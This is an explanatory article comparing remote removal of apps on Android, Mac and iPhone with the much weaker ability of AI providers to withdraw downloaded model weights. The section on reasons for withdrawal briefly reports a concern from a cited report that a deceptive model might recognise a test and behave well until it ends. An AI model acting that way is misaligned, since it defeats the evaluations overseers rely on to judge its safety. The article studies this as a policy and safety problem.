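# Remote removal of installed software, and whether deployed AI models can be withdrawn the same way

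## What it means to withdraw software or an AI model

Google can delete an app from an Android phone without any action by the phone's owner. According to Google's *On-device protections*, the phone's malware scanner, Google Play Protect, checks installed apps once a day and automatically removes the most harmful ones. The owner may learn of the removal only afterward, through a notification.

Suppose a laptop's owner downloads an AI model, a file of about 5 gigabytes, from a public website and runs it with a free program that works offline. Months later, the company that made the model finds a serious fault in it. The company can take the file down from the website, but it has no program on the laptop that could delete the copy on command. The NTIA, a US government agency for telecommunications policy, notes that developers who publish a model this way cannot take access back, and that users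 can go on sharing their copies.

The platform owner is the company that controls the device's operating system or app store, which in the phone case is Google. The provider is the company or group that built and released an AI model. The device owner is the person or organisation whose hardware runs the program or model. Google can delete the app because it already has a privileged program on the phone, while the provider of the laptop's model has no comparable program on the laptop. How far Google's power could extend to AI models therefore depends a good deal on where a model runs and who holds copies of it.

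### Four acts that get confused

Withdrawal, in the broad sense, is any measure meant to end the use of a released program or model. When people say that a company "pulled" an app or a model, they can mean at least four different acts.

- Delisting takes a program or model out of a store or repository while installed copies keep working. When an app leaves the Play Store because it may access personal information, Google alerts the people who have it, and they can choose to uninstall it.
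- Cutting off a server ends a service that users reach over the internet. The French AI company Mistral did this on 30 March 2025, when it retired its model Mistral Large 2.0.
- Remote disabling leaves an installed copy in place but stops it from running. Play Protect does this to harmful apps of the less severe kind.
- Remote removal deletes an installed copy by a command sent from elsewhere. Google first used it in June 2010, as Cannings (2010), in *Exercising Our Remote Application Removal Feature*, reported, on copies of two apps that were still on phones after their author had taken them out of the store.

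These acts differ in how much they leave behind. After a delisting, a device owner who ignores the alert still has a working app. A disabled app does not open, but its data is recoverable, and Google keeps it disabled unless the user re-enables it. Removal deletes the app, and Google can also block future installs so that users cannot immediately reinstall it.

Cutting off a server is the most thorough of the four when the program exists only on that server. Mistral Large 2.0 also existed elsewhere. The page in Mistral's documentation that marks the model as retired still links to a downloadable copy. Customers who used Mistral's own service had to switch to something else, but anyone with a copy and strong enough hardware could keep using the model.

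### What an AI model consists of

An app is a program, so deleting it leaves nothing to run. An AI model consists of a set of learned numbers, called weights, and a program that uses them to produce output.

The weights are a file of numbers, called parameters, learned in training. Current models have billions of parameters, sometimes trillions. The weights can't produce output without a runner, the program that loads them and does the calculations. For a text model, the runner splits the user's text into short fragments, turns the fragments into numbers and puts those through a long series of calculations with the weights. This produces a score for every fragment that could come next. The runner uses the scores to pick a fragment, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

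Weights and runner usually come from different people and are only loosely tied to each other. For example, the open-source project ggml designed GGUF, a common file format for weights, so that a single file would hold all the information needed to load the model. The file contains a short header, a list of labelled facts about the model (such as its architecture) and then the weights. The format does not require a connection to the provider, at loading time or afterwards.

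Different programs, called runners, can open the same weights file, just as different players can open the same video file. One runner, llama.cpp, is free, works on a wide range of hardware, "locally and in the cloud", and opens a local model file with a one-line command. A compatibility table from the chip maker NVIDIA lists both llama.cpp and another runner, vLLM, for the same 8-billion-parameter model from Mistral. If a platform owner disabled one runner, the device owner could install another and open the same file.

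### Where a model runs

A hosted model runs on servers its provider controls. Users send it text over the internet and get text back, and the weights never leave those servers. A phone app for using such a model does not contain the model itself.

An on-device model runs on the device owner's hardware, typically a phone or a laptop, where its weights are stored. The device owner may have chosen to download the weights, or a platform owner may have installed them with its other software.

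Rented servers are an intermediate case. A customer of a cloud company such as Amazon, Google or Microsoft can load a model's weights onto a machine in that company's data centre and run the model there. The model's provider may not be involved, but the customer does not own the hardware, so the cloud company can shut the machine down.

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download, whatever machine they run on. Leung (2026), in *Moonshot AI releases full model weights of its Kimi K3*, draws the usual contrast between closed models, which users can reach only through the provider's paid interface, and open-weight models, which they can run on their own infrastructure. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters, and its weights are free to download.

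One model can be in all of these places at once. Mistral offers its largest model, Mistral Large 4, as a hosted model through its own interface. In October 2026 it also put the weights on Hugging Face, a public repository for AI models. In its announcement, Mistral promised developers and institutions "the power to own, customize, and control their AI". Independence from the provider is a large part of the appeal of open weights for a business or a government. A provider that kept a way to delete downloaded copies would be withholding some of the control it had advertised. This is a commercial reason, in addition to the technical ones, not to expect such a feature.

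### How much space a model takes

The size of a weights file follows from two numbers:

size in bytes = number of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

Dividing by 8 converts bits to bytes. The number of bits per parameter can vary. Developers often use 16 or 32, and anyone who has the weights can round them to fewer bits, which is called quantisation. This makes the file smaller and the model somewhat less accurate. The new file's contents also differ from the provider's original, although users would regard it as the same model.

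At 4 bits, a model with 8 billion parameters takes 8 billion × 4 ÷ 8 = 4 billion bytes, or 4 gigabytes (GB). A model with a trillion parameters takes 500 GB. Real files are somewhat larger because the common "4-bit" methods keep some numbers at higher precision. The documentation for llama.cpp's *quantize*, the tool that does the rounding, gives an average of 4.89 bits per parameter for one popular method. That method shrinks Meta's Llama 3.1 8B from 32.1 GB at 32 bits to 4.9 GB. *Mistral Large 4*, Unsloth's guide to running that model on one's own hardware, lists a 4-bit file of 605 GB.

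| Model | Parameters | Formula at 4 bits | Actual "4-bit" file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 billion | 4 GB | 4.9 GB |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 70 billion | 35 GB | 43.1 GB |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 203 GB | 249.1 GB |
| Mistral Large 4 | 1.05 trillion | 525 GB | 605 GB |

Disk space is seldom the obstacle, since an ordinary external drive holds 605 GB, but enough memory is harder to provide. According to llama.cpp, the runner loads the whole file into memory, so a model needs about as much memory as disk space, plus some for the calculations. For the 123-billion-parameter Mistral Large 2.0, the formula gives a size of 246 GB at 16 bits and about 62 GB at 4 bits. Mistral lists memory requirements of 297 GB and 75 GB, roughly a fifth more in both cases.

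An 8-billion-parameter model at 4 bits fits comfortably on many laptops. A trillion-parameter model normally needs a server with several accelerators, the specialised chips that do most of the calculation in AI. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* that Mistral's own compressed version runs on four Nvidia B200 or B300 chips. The model uses only 52 billion of its parameters at a time, which reduces the calculation but not the memory required, because the next fragment of text may need different ones.

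Compression, though, keeps moving the boundary between models that can run on a personal computer and models that need a server. Unsloth's smallest version of Mistral Large 4 takes 233 GB, or about 1.8 bits per parameter, and should fit on a desktop computer with 256 GB of memory. Unsloth measured how often a compressed version's first choice for the next fragment of text matched the full model's, and found a match rate of 90.6% for the 233 GB file and 97.8% for the 605 GB one. The smaller file is noticeably worse, but it is still a usable copy of one of the strongest open-weight models, on a machine that a private person can buy. When a large model is withdrawn, its size limits how many people can run it on their own hardware much more than it limits how many can keep a copy.

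### Why anyone would withdraw a released model

*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), a report on emergency planning for AI companies, gives several reasons why providers may need to withdraw a model even if they tested it before release. Methods for assessing a model's risks are immature, and the range of possible uses is too wide for tests to cover. Some faults appear only when a model interacts with other systems or with people determined to misuse it, and some harms take time to develop. The report also raises the possibility that a deceptive model might recognise a test and behave well until it is over.

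A model can also become more dangerous after release without any change to its weights if users connect it to outside tools, build programs that let it work through long tasks on its own, or find better ways to prompt it. O'Brien and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which a company raises its hourly limit on user requests after a long period of safe use. The higher limit happens to make a class of automated agents practical for the first time, and a political group uses them in a campaign to destabilise a small country. Tests of the original model would probably have missed this danger because it came from what people built around the model.

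The invented company keeps its model running but restores the old limit for everyone except pre-approved customers whose work is critical to safety, such as emergency services. Full shutdown is the last item on the report's list of measures, after restrictions on particular users, request frequency, the model's capabilities and permitted uses. The report favors the milder options partly because customers come to depend on a model, and a company that could only choose between full access and shutdown might hesitate too long.

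A court or government can also order a withdrawal that the provider opposes. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* argues that US law could ban open-weight models that fail a safety assessment, and that the ban would reach the repositories and cloud companies through which most people get or run them. The article concedes that offshore facilities are a real enforcement problem. Its proposal is weaker against copies already on people's own machines, which keep working without a repository or cloud company. O'Brien and colleagues limit their proposals to models where the provider, or another party upstream of the user, still controls access. They exclude open-source models because the restrictions would be "largely unenforceable" there.

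## How a platform owner removes an installed app

In June 2010, Google deleted two apps by the security researcher Jon Oberheide from phones, including his own. Within days, he explained how the deletion worked in *Remote Kill and Install on Google Android* (Oberheide, 2010). Google and Apple have since built other mechanisms, some of which delete a program while others only stop it from starting. Their requirements for the device and its owner differ, and those requirements largely determine whether similar mechanisms could work on AI models.

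### The delete command on early Android phones

One of Oberheide's apps, RootStrap, demonstrated an attack. It periodically contacted a server for code and ran that code outside the environment that normally contains Android apps. An attacker could spread such an app under an innocent name, wait for someone to discover a flaw in the core of the operating system, and send every copy the code to exploit it before phone companies shipped a fix. Oberheide also put RootStrap in Google's store disguised as a preview of a *Twilight* film. About 200 people downloaded it in the first 24 hours, and he never sent it anything malicious.

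After *Forbes* covered his talk about the project, Google asked Oberheide to take the apps out of the store, and he did. Later that day his phone showed notices that Google had removed them. Cannings, who led Android security at the time, described the apps as misleading but not malicious, and said most people had already uninstalled them because they were practically useless. Google's first known use of remote removal was therefore on harmless apps, and nobody was likely to object.

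According to Oberheide, the removal worked like this:

1. The phone keeps an encrypted connection to Google's servers open at all times. A background program, GTalkService, maintains the connection, restores it when the phone moves between networks, and regularly sends a tiny message to confirm that it still works.
2. Google sends a message called REMOVE_ASSET through the connection to every Android phone, identifying the app to delete.
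3. The phone's store program, which has the right to install and delete apps, receives the message and deletes the app.
4. The phone notifies its owner.

The device's owner plays no part in the removal. Google needed very little equipment specifically for this, because the connection it used to remove apps already carried notifications for other apps and handled ordinary installations from the store.

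Those installations used a counterpart message, INSTALL_ASSET. When someone pressed "Install", the phone sent a request to Google, whose servers sent back an INSTALL_ASSET message, and the phone then downloaded and installed the app. Threatpost's 2011 article *When Angry Birds Attack* points out that the user gave approval in one program, while another program installed the app whenever a message arrived. Anyone who could forge the message could therefore install an app without the user's approval.

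Three days after his first post, Oberheide tested whether a forgery would work (*A Peek Inside the GTalkService Connection*, 2010). He ran Android in an emulator, a program that imitates a phone on a computer, and added his own certificate to the list of authorities that the emulated phone trusted. This let him intercept and read the traffic between the phone and Google. He then installed a game, *Replica Island*, and captured the INSTALL_ASSET message. It contained the game's name, size and download address, and a field labelled "asset_signature".

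Oberheide found that the field labelled as a signature actually held a hash, a short number calculated from the contents of a file. He calculated the hash of the game's installation file himself and got the same value. A hash lets the phone check that it has downloaded the right file, but it doesn't prove who sent the message, because anyone can calculate one. A digital signature would prove this, because only the holder of a secret key can produce it. An attacker who controlled the connection could therefore put a malicious app on a server and send the phone a message with the app's address and hash. The phone would download the app, find that the hash matched, and install it without asking the owner.

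Oberheide skipped the harder step, breaking the encryption, by changing the emulator's settings to give himself control of the connection. He then showed what an attacker could do after breaking it. He argued that Google should also sign the messages, so that a network security failure would not give an attacker control of the phone. He examined only the install message. If the removal message had no better protection, the same attacker could have deleted apps, including security apps.

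An attacker could misuse the install route without breaking the encryption. In early 2011, Google opened a web version of its store, from which people could send apps to their phones. *How I Almost Won Pwn2Own via XSS* (Oberheide, 2011) reported a flaw in the site that let an attacker install any app, with any permissions, on the phone of anyone who clicked a malicious link. The attack worked on every Android device and version. Google fixed the flaw and paid Oberheide $1,337. Rapid7's *R7-2015-02* (2015) describes a similar problem. A gap in the store website's protections, combined with browser flaws on many phones running Android 4.3 or earlier, let an attacker install and start any app from the Play Store.

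In both cases the attacker would have caused Google's own servers to send the phone a genuine message, so the signature that Oberheide recommended in 2010 would not have helped. To keep a removal channel safe, a platform owner has to protect everything that can trigger a command, including its websites and the accounts of its users and staff. An attacker gains more by taking over a channel that reaches more devices.

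### Google Play Protect

Google's present system begins with a scan on the phone by Play Protect, which looks for what Google calls potentially harmful applications. The daily scan covers every app on the device, whether it came from the Play Store or not. Google says these scans cover a total of 200 billion apps a day. To save data, the phone contacts Google's servers during the daily scan only if it finds something suspicious. A user can also start a full scan at any time, and the phone gets the latest information from Google before that scan begins.

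Google Play Protect disables or deletes an app if Google considers it harmful enough. For less harmful apps, the phone only warns the owner, who can tap the notification to uninstall the app. Google tells users that they get a notice after an automatic removal "in most cases," so some apps may be removed without one.

A phone's owner can ignore a warning or re-enable a disabled app, but can't simply reinstall a deleted one if Google has blocked it. The owner can also switch off Play Protect's app scanning in the Play Store's settings. Play Protect is on by default, and Google recommends leaving it on. If an employer manages the phone, Google says an administrator can force Play Protect to stay on and receive a report when it finds a harmful app.

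Play Protect also checks apps during installation. It compares an app from outside the Play Store with known malware and looks for similarities that suggest an altered version. If it finds no match, it may prompt the user to send the app to Google, which analyzes the code and returns a verdict shortly afterward. Play Protect may block an app before this analysis if the user downloaded it through a browser, messaging app or file manager and it requests permissions that fraudsters often abuse, such as access to text messages. Developers can appeal against a wrong classification.

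Play Protect can recognise well-known harmful apps and block their installation even when a phone is offline, and it runs a full scan once the phone reconnects. Until then, the phone can't receive updates about apps that Google has classified as harmful since the connection was lost.

### Apple's route: approval and refusal to launch

Apple relies more on approval. Its devices check a program's credentials before starting it, and Apple can cancel those credentials later.

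A developer signs a program with a secret key, and Apple issues a certificate confirming whose key it is. If anyone changes the program afterwards, the signature no longer matches. Mac software can also be notarized, which means the developer sends Apple the finished program and Apple approves it if it finds no known malicious content. Apple's *App security overview* states that Macs with macOS 10.15 or later refuse by default to launch an app that Apple has not notarized. When a user opens software downloaded from outside the App Store, a part of the system called Gatekeeper checks, according to Apple, that it comes from an identified developer, is notarized and has not been altered since.

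Apple can withdraw its approval of an app in two ways. Kandji's *macOS Security Features*, a guide for company administrators, explains that when Apple discovers new malware, it may revoke the developer's certificate and the app's notarization. Revoking notarization is the narrower measure. Apple's *Understand how XProtect works* describes notarization as effective against known files, which the Mac can identify by their hashes, and notes that it also works on apps the user has launched before. Apple can thus disable an app remotely without deleting it, even if the app ran on that Mac the previous day.

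Revoking a certificate can affect everything a developer has signed. In 2020 the Mac blogger Tsai collected reports about a developer whose ten Mac apps all stopped launching after Apple revoked his certificates, though nothing else had changed on his customers' machines. The apps were still on sale in the App Store at the time.

A platform owner can also revoke certificates early in an attack. In February 2021 the security company Red Canary had watched Silver Sparrow, malware found on Macs, for more than a week without seeing it do anything harmful. Apple revoked the certificates of the developer accounts behind it. MacRumors' *Apple Takes Step to Prevent Further Spread of 'Silver Sparrow' Malware* (2021) describes the effect as preventing new infections, a more modest result than removing the malware from Macs that already had it.

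XProtect, the Mac's built-in antivirus system, handles the clean-up. Apple writes rules that describe patterns in malicious files and sends them to Macs separately from system updates. By default, a Mac checks for new rules daily, while notarization updates arrive much more often. When XProtect detects malware, it blocks the program, moves it to the Trash and alerts the user. Another component removes existing infections and periodically checks for them again.

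That component can tell the user much less than Google's removal notice does. The Eclectic Light Company's *How does XProtect?* (2024) describes a case in which the only visible sign was a request to authenticate a change to Xcode, Apple's tool for programmers, and the request didn't mention malware. A user who doesn't know that software has been removed can't easily tell when the platform owner has made a mistake.

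Apple has tighter control over the iPhone because in most countries ordinary users can get apps only from its store. It had a removal switch early on. In August 2008, soon after the store opened, a developer noticed that the iPhone's software contained an address where it could look up a list of forbidden apps. The list was empty at the time, according to ITPro's *iPhone has hidden 'kill switch'*. Steve Jobs, then Apple's chief executive, confirmed to the *Wall Street Journal* that Apple could act against apps on customers' phones. He argued that a malicious app might get into the store by mistake and steal personal data, and that "we would be irresponsible not to have a lever like that to pull" (quoted in Consumerist's *Jobs Confirms iPhone 'Kill Switch'*, 2008).

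Jobs's confirmation of the switch left it unclear how it worked. ITPro wrote that it disabled apps, while the NZ Herald wrote that it wiped them. The Herald also noted that nobody had established whether the list the developer found was the switch Jobs meant. The newspaper called the list the "Core Location blacklist", after the part of the iPhone's software that gives apps the phone's position, so the list may have had a narrower purpose than disabling or wiping apps.

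More recently, Apple has had to let iPhone users in the EU install apps from other stores and from some developers' websites. Apple can still disable those apps because it controls the operating system. The apps must also pass notarization, which on the iPhone includes a human review and an automatic malware check. MacRumors' *This is How Notarization Will Work for iOS Apps* explains that if Apple finds known malware in an installed app, the app will no longer launch and Apple will stop new installations.

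Compulsory approval blocks programs that the platform owner has never seen, whereas a list of forbidden programs lets them run until someone adds them. Even a slightly altered copy of an approved program loses its approval. Compulsory approval also restricts everyone who writes or uses unapproved software, including people with no harmful purpose. Apple accepts that drawback on the iPhone, but on the Mac it lets users override Gatekeeper unless an administrator prevents it. Apple's *Intro to app security for macOS* states that Mac users are free to run "completely unsigned and untrusted code".

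### Android developer verification

Google is moving Android some way towards approval because a developer whose malicious app it had taken down could formerly return under a new name with a new app. Under developer verification, developers must prove their identity to Google and register their apps before people can install them in the normal way. Google's *Understanding Android developer verification* compares this to an airport identity check, which is separate from the bag inspection. Google confirms who the developer is but does not review the app's content as part of the process.

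Android Authority's *We finally know how Android's new app verification rules will actually work* (2025) describes what happens when someone installs an app for the first time. A service on the phone called the Android Developer Verifier checks whether a verified developer has registered the app's package name, which is its unique identifier, together with the key that signed it. Because a phone can't store every registered pair, it stores those for popular apps and queries Google about the rest, so some installations need an internet connection. An app store can avoid the extra query by supplying a token that proves the app's registration.

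If Google catches a developer distributing malware, it can block the installation of all that developer's apps for a period it has not specified. This applies even when someone else wrote the malware, because criminals sometimes buy established accounts. As with Apple's certificates, one decision can affect many apps. However, the block doesn't delete copies that people already have.

The requirement took effect in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand on 30 September 2026. To prepare for it, Google began automatically installing the new service on most Android devices in June, according to the announcement *Android developer verification* (Forsythe, 2026). Phone owners did not have to agree or do anything. A platform owner that already has a privileged program on a device can use it to install another.

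So far the rule applies only to apps that people install from seven participating stores, including Google Play and the stores of Samsung and Xiaomi, according to Google's *Frequently asked questions*. It does not yet cover sideloading, which means installing an app directly from a file. It also covers only devices that run Android 7 or later and are certified, meaning they meet Google's requirements for carrying its apps. In November Google announced that the worldwide rollout would begin in January 2027 with the same seven distributors. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Android developer verification will reach every install source* that the rule will extend to every source of apps over the following months.

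Even then, Google intends to leave two routes open for unregistered apps. Android Debug Bridge, or adb, is a developers' tool that installs apps on a phone from a computer. It needs no registration and has no waiting period. The other route is the "advanced flow", a one-time change of settings on the phone itself. Google describes the steps:

1. The owner turns on developer mode and confirms that nobody is coaching them.
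2. The owner restarts the phone, which cuts off any call or remote connection a scammer might be using, and unlocks it again.
3. The owner waits a day and then confirms the change with a fingerprint, face or PIN.
4. The owner chooses whether to allow unregistered apps for seven days or indefinitely. Each installation still brings up a warning.

The one-day wait before installation is meant to counter a type of fraud in which a scammer keeps a victim on the phone, invents an emergency and talks them through the security warnings. The wait gives the victim time to hang up and ask someone else. For people who know what they want to install, it is only a nuisance.

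Smaller exceptions also apply. Employers can install unregistered apps on phones they manage. Students and hobbyists can use a free account without showing identification, but must authorise each recipient's device. Google has raised the limit for these accounts from 20 devices to 50. The check also does not run on phones in countries under comprehensive sanctions, because US law prevents Google from verifying developers there.

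An unregistered app that is already on a phone keeps working, but its updates fail unless the phone's owner uses adb or the advanced flow. Without updates, the app gets no security fixes and may eventually stop working with the services it depends on. Android Authority reported that commenters on a Reddit post by Google questioned why Google should block updates to apps already installed.

F-Droid, a repository of open-source Android apps, has the more basic objection that Google "can modify, restrict, or remove" the advanced flow "at any time", according to a statement quoted in *Google Unveils Its "Advanced Flow" for Unverified Third-Party App Installation*. Google can do this because it delivers the flow through Google Play Services, which it updates separately from the operating system. When F-Droid wrote this, Google had published only a description of the flow. Google has since released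 it, which answers the suspicion that it might never appear, but Google can still remove it.

Enforcement has begun in the first four countries without any obvious breakdown, according to an Ars Technica report quoted in Slashdot's *Google Will Launch Android App Verification Requirement Globally In January 2027* (2026). By November, developers had registered millions of apps, which Google says account for more than 99% of Android installs worldwide. The figure is probably high largely because of the Play Store. In June, Forsythe said registration covered nearly all installs from Google Play but only "a large majority" of those from elsewhere. The percentage also measures compliance, so it doesn't show whether the policy has achieved its aim of reducing the number of malicious apps that reach people's phones.

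The change is unpopular among enthusiasts. In a reader poll cited by Keverenge (2026) in *Android's controversial new sideloading rules are officially here*, 82% of respondents called the approach overkill or thought it made Android less open. People who answer such a poll are much more likely than most phone owners to sideload apps, and they will have to go through the advanced flow, or find some other way around the rule, once it covers every source. Simons (2026), in *Android’s controversial sideloading rules go global in January*, expects sideloading to become more annoying for Android users everywhere.

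### The five conditions for remote removal

These mechanisms depend on the same five conditions: a privileged program on the device, a way to recognise the installed copy, a channel to send the command, control over other ways to run the app, and a device owner who gains from the removal. Each condition can be met only partly, and a weakness in one can make removal fail even if the others are met.

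Android and Apple's systems keep apps in separate compartments, so an ordinary app has no permission to delete another. Removal needs a program with wider permissions, such as Android's store program, Play Protect or XProtect. The platform owner usually installs this program before the customer first turns on the device. A company without such a program can only publish a warning or stop offering downloads, and hope that people delete their copies. Play Protect therefore can't remove apps from an Android phone that lacks Google's software or whose owner has turned off scanning.

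The privileged program also has to recognise what it should remove. A hash identifies one exact file and almost never matches another by accident, but changing a single character of the file produces a different hash, so a dangerous copy can survive. XProtect's broader rules can catch variants that Apple has not seen before, and Google compares suspicious apps with known malware. Broader rules are also more likely to match something harmless and remove software people wanted. Checking programs in advance can fail too. Apple mistakenly approved malware more than once, as ITPro reported in *Common malware slipped past the macOS notarization process twice*. For AI models, exact matching would work poorly against anyone who wanted to avoid it, since quantising the weights is enough to produce a different file.

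A removal command takes effect only once it reaches the device. Android's 2010 design kept a connection open permanently, so Google could reach a phone within moments if it was online. In other designs, the device has to check for commands itself. The Eclectic Light Company's *How does your Mac know when Apple revokes a developer certificate?* (2020) reports a scheduled task on the Mac that checked for revocations, initially set to run every three days. It infers that Macs keep their own list of revoked certificates and refresh it at intervals. Between refreshes, a Mac relying on that list could still accept a certificate that Apple had revoked. A permanently offline device never receives commands or updates to the list. The channel must also be secure, because an attacker who could forge commands would have the same power as the platform owner.

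Deleting an app achieves little if the user can easily get another copy and run it. That is why Google can block reinstallation after a removal and wants to know who developers are. Apple restricts other ways to run a program most tightly on the iPhone and much less on the Mac, and Android falls in between. Where a platform owner lacks this control, removal still helps people who wouldn't look for another copy, probably including most malware victims, but it does little against someone determined to use the program. An AI model is harder to contain than an ordinary app because several interchangeable programs can open the same weights file.

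Removal is easier when it leaves the device owner better off. Someone whose phone has a password-stealing app wants it gone, and has no reason to turn off Play Protect, ignore the notice or look for a fresh copy. Jobs defended the iPhone's switch with an example of this kind. The advanced flow relies on a similar assumption, that a scam victim with a day to think will side with Google. But a device owner who wants to keep a program has a motive to undermine each of the other four conditions, and can disconnect the device, change its settings or, on many computers, replace the operating system. Someone who has deliberately downloaded an AI model and finds it useful is in much the same position as an Android enthusiast with an unregistered app, even if the model's provider has excellent reasons for wanting it back.

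## How completely and how fast removal has worked

Google first used remote removal against malware in March 2011, nine months after it deleted Oberheide's two harmless apps. The malware, which security researchers called DroidDream, had already changed the phones, so deleting the infected apps did not fully repair them.

### DroidDream

DroidDream came in more than 50 apps in Google's store, then called Android Market. Prince (2011) reported in *Google Android Malware Threat Targets App Market* that the apps had appeared under three developer names. Google's Android team heard about them on the evening of Tuesday 1 March. Cannings (2011) wrote in *An Update on Android Market Security* that the team removed the apps from the store within minutes and was deleting installed copies by Saturday.

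Estimates of the number of victims vary. Claburn (2011), in *Google Targets Android Malware Using Kill Switch*, reports an estimate by the security company Symantec that between 50,000 and 200,000 people downloaded at least one of 52 apps in the four days they were available. A Google spokesman quoted in LinuxInsider's *Google Remote-Detonates Dirty Apps, Promises to Do Better* said the number of downloaders was about 260,000. He added that Google did not know how many of them had opened an infected app, and the malware did nothing until someone did. Engadget's *Google flips Android kill switch, destroys a batch of malicious apps (update)* (2011) gave the same number as a count of "affected phones", which is probably too high because some downloaders may never have opened an infected app.

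Once opened, an infected app used known flaws in Android to escape the sandbox that normally confines it. It then installed a second app as part of the system, which the owner could not see or uninstall without special permission. Deleting the original app left the second one in place, so Google also sent affected phones a program, "Android Market Security Tool March 2011", that undid the exploit without any action by the owner.

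Google delisted the DroidDream apps within minutes, but cleaning up the installed copies took days. On a Saturday, it told owners to expect an email about the repair within 72 hours, so some phones may not have been repaired until 8 March, a week after Google learned of the malware. Randy Abrams of the security company ESET complained to LinuxInsider that the delay gave DroidDream plenty of time to steal information.

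The repair could not recover data that the malware had already sent. Cannings believed that the attackers had obtained only the phones' identifying codes and Android versions, but acknowledged that they could have accessed more. Jon Larimer, an IBM researcher, recommended a factory reset for affected phones because an attacker with such deep access could have hidden other components. A cleaned phone could also remain vulnerable to the same attack. Google had fixed the flaws in Android 2.2.2, but Digital Trends noted that many people were still waiting for their carrier to send the update and that many older phones would never get it.

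Within days of Google releasing its malware removal tool for Android, criminals were circulating an altered copy. Dark Reading's *Phony Google Android Market Security Tool Spreads More Malware* (2011) reports that Symantec found the copy in a Chinese app store and that it was apparently built to make phones send text messages.

Google did not say how many copies it deleted, so outsiders cannot work out what share of the 260,000 it reached. The case also shows that removing a program does not reverse what the program has done. The same would apply to an AI agent with permission to install software on the computer it runs on.

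### When a security product can only warn

*A Large-scale Temporal Measurement of Android Malicious Apps* (Shen, Vervier and Stringhini, 2021) measures what happens to harmful apps when nobody sends a delete command. It uses data collected between January 2019 and February 2020 from 11.7 million Android devices whose owners had installed Norton's security product and agreed to share data. Norton's product ran as an ordinary app, so it could detect a harmful app but not delete it. It showed an alert to the owner, who then had to decide whether to remove the app.

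If a later scan found the harmful app still installed, the product recorded it again. The time between the first and last records on a device shows roughly how long the owner kept the app after the first alert. To avoid relying on Norton's judgment alone, the researchers counted an app as harmful only if at least four antivirus products had flagged it on VirusTotal, a service that checks files with many such products.

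Harmful apps stayed on devices for an average of 24 days after detection according to the paper's abstract, or 20.2 days according to its detailed results. The times varied widely. The most common family of harmful apps, jiagu, lasted 4.8 days on average. About four in five affected devices no longer had it by then, but some still had it after 414 days, almost the whole length of the study. Most owners seem to have acted within days, though a minority did nothing for months.

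People probably acted faster when they could see the harm. Owners removed koler, a malware family that displayed fake FBI warnings, after half an hour on average. Another family, which locked the screen, lasted about four hours. Malware as a whole stayed on phones for 20.3 days, compared with 13.1 for adware and similar nuisances, even though it was more dangerous. An owner who would want a harmful app gone may still leave it installed because the phone seems to work.

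Shen and colleagues included only apps that they had seen at least twice on the same device. This raises the average because it excludes apps that owners deleted straight after the first alert. But some apps were still installed when the study ended, which lowers the average. The sample consists of people who had chosen to install a security product, and owners less interested in security might respond even more slowly.

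The study can't show how fast Google's automatic deletion works, because any app that Play Protect removed before Norton's product had recorded it twice never entered the data. The researchers acknowledge that they could not observe certain events on devices protected by Play Protect. Their results are still good evidence that warnings work slowly, which is a reason to want automatic deletion.

The provider of a downloadable AI model could not send even these repeated alerts, since it has no program on users' devices.

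### Copies that move to other stores and phones

Shen and colleagues also estimated how long harmful apps remained in stores. They could not see the stores' records, so they measured the time between the first and last times a device in their sample installed an app from a given store. This averaged 77 days for Google Play and 34 days for other stores. Both figures are lower bounds, because an app may have been available before the first of these installations or after the last.

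Google was not necessarily slower than its rivals. More people use Google Play, so a late installation from there was more likely to show up in the sample, which lengthens the measured interval. The researchers suggest that Google may also give developers more time to remove an offending component. Some of the apps were harmful only by a broad definition, such as a family of apps with an advertising component from inMobi, a preferred partner of Google's. The broad definition can't explain much of the delay, however, because apps classed as outright malware lasted just as long on Google Play, at 79 days.

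Removal from one store did not always end an app's distribution. The researchers found about 3,500 harmful apps that moved, meaning that the last installation from one store came before the first from another. One app appeared in the phone maker Oppo's store in early August 2019 and reached three devices in the sample. Later that month it reached two through Vivo's store, and from September to January it reached 215 through Google Play. The order could be partly chance because there were so few early sightings, but the Google Play count shows how many more devices a larger store can reach.

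Apps that had moved usually lasted for less time in their new store than harmful apps in general:

| Store | All harmful apps, average days | Those that came from another store, average days |
|---|---|---|
| Google Play | 77.6 | 57.9 |
| Bazaar | 65.8 | 63.8 |
| Samsung | 52.6 | 23.7 |
| Huawei | 30.0 | 63.5 |
| Xiaomi | 29.9 | 10.4 |
| Oppo | 28.3 | 10.3 |

According to the researchers, a likely reason is that security companies had already learned to recognise these apps in the store they came from. Huawei's store was the exception. A shared way to recognise an app evidently helps, but each store still has to act on it.

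When people replaced their phones, Samsung's transfer tool copied 14,038 harmful apps to 35,557 new phones in the sample, along with the owners' other apps and settings. The harmful apps stayed on the new phones for 93 days on average, more than four times as long as harmful apps overall. Delisting an app does not prevent this, because the tool can restore apps that owners can no longer download. The long stay may be due as much to the owners as to the tool, because an app that was still installed at the transfer had often belonged to someone who ignored it on the old phone too. AI models are even simpler to copy, because anyone can move a weights file to a new computer without a special tool.

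### Browser extensions after delisting

More recent evidence comes from browser extensions, small programs that add functions to a web browser, such as saving a picture of a whole page. Extensions run inside the browser, so the browser can serve as the privileged program and its maker can disable an extension remotely, though the maker does not always do so immediately.

According to Google's *Chrome Web Store review process*, when an extension is taken down for an ordinary violation, installed copies keep running and users receive no immediate notice. If the developer has not fixed the problem after "several weeks", Chrome disables the extension and informs the user, who can turn it back on. If Google finds malware, Chrome disables the extension on all devices and users cannot re-enable it, but the files stay until the user removes them. According to Sophos, 500 malicious extensions that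 Google had suspended stopped working automatically, but users had to uninstall them.

News reports often warn that a takedown does not protect users who already have the extension. In July 2026, Google and Microsoft removed ModHeader, an extension with more than 1.6 million downloads, from their stores after researchers found hidden code that could collect the addresses of sites people visited. SC Media's *Malicious ModHeader extension pulled from Chrome and Edge stores* (2026) warned that existing users remained at risk. Windows Central's *Millions of users were unknowingly tracked in a 7‑year Chrome and Edge* gave similar advice about a group of spyware extensions. These warnings may not contradict Google's rules, since a disabled extension stays in the browser, but neither article gives the number of copies still running.

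Disabling can also be patchy. In August 2026, Google delisted GoFullPage, a screenshot extension with more than 11 million users. Android Authority (2026) reported that the extension stopped working for only some users. The developer attributed the removal to a copyright issue, not a security problem.

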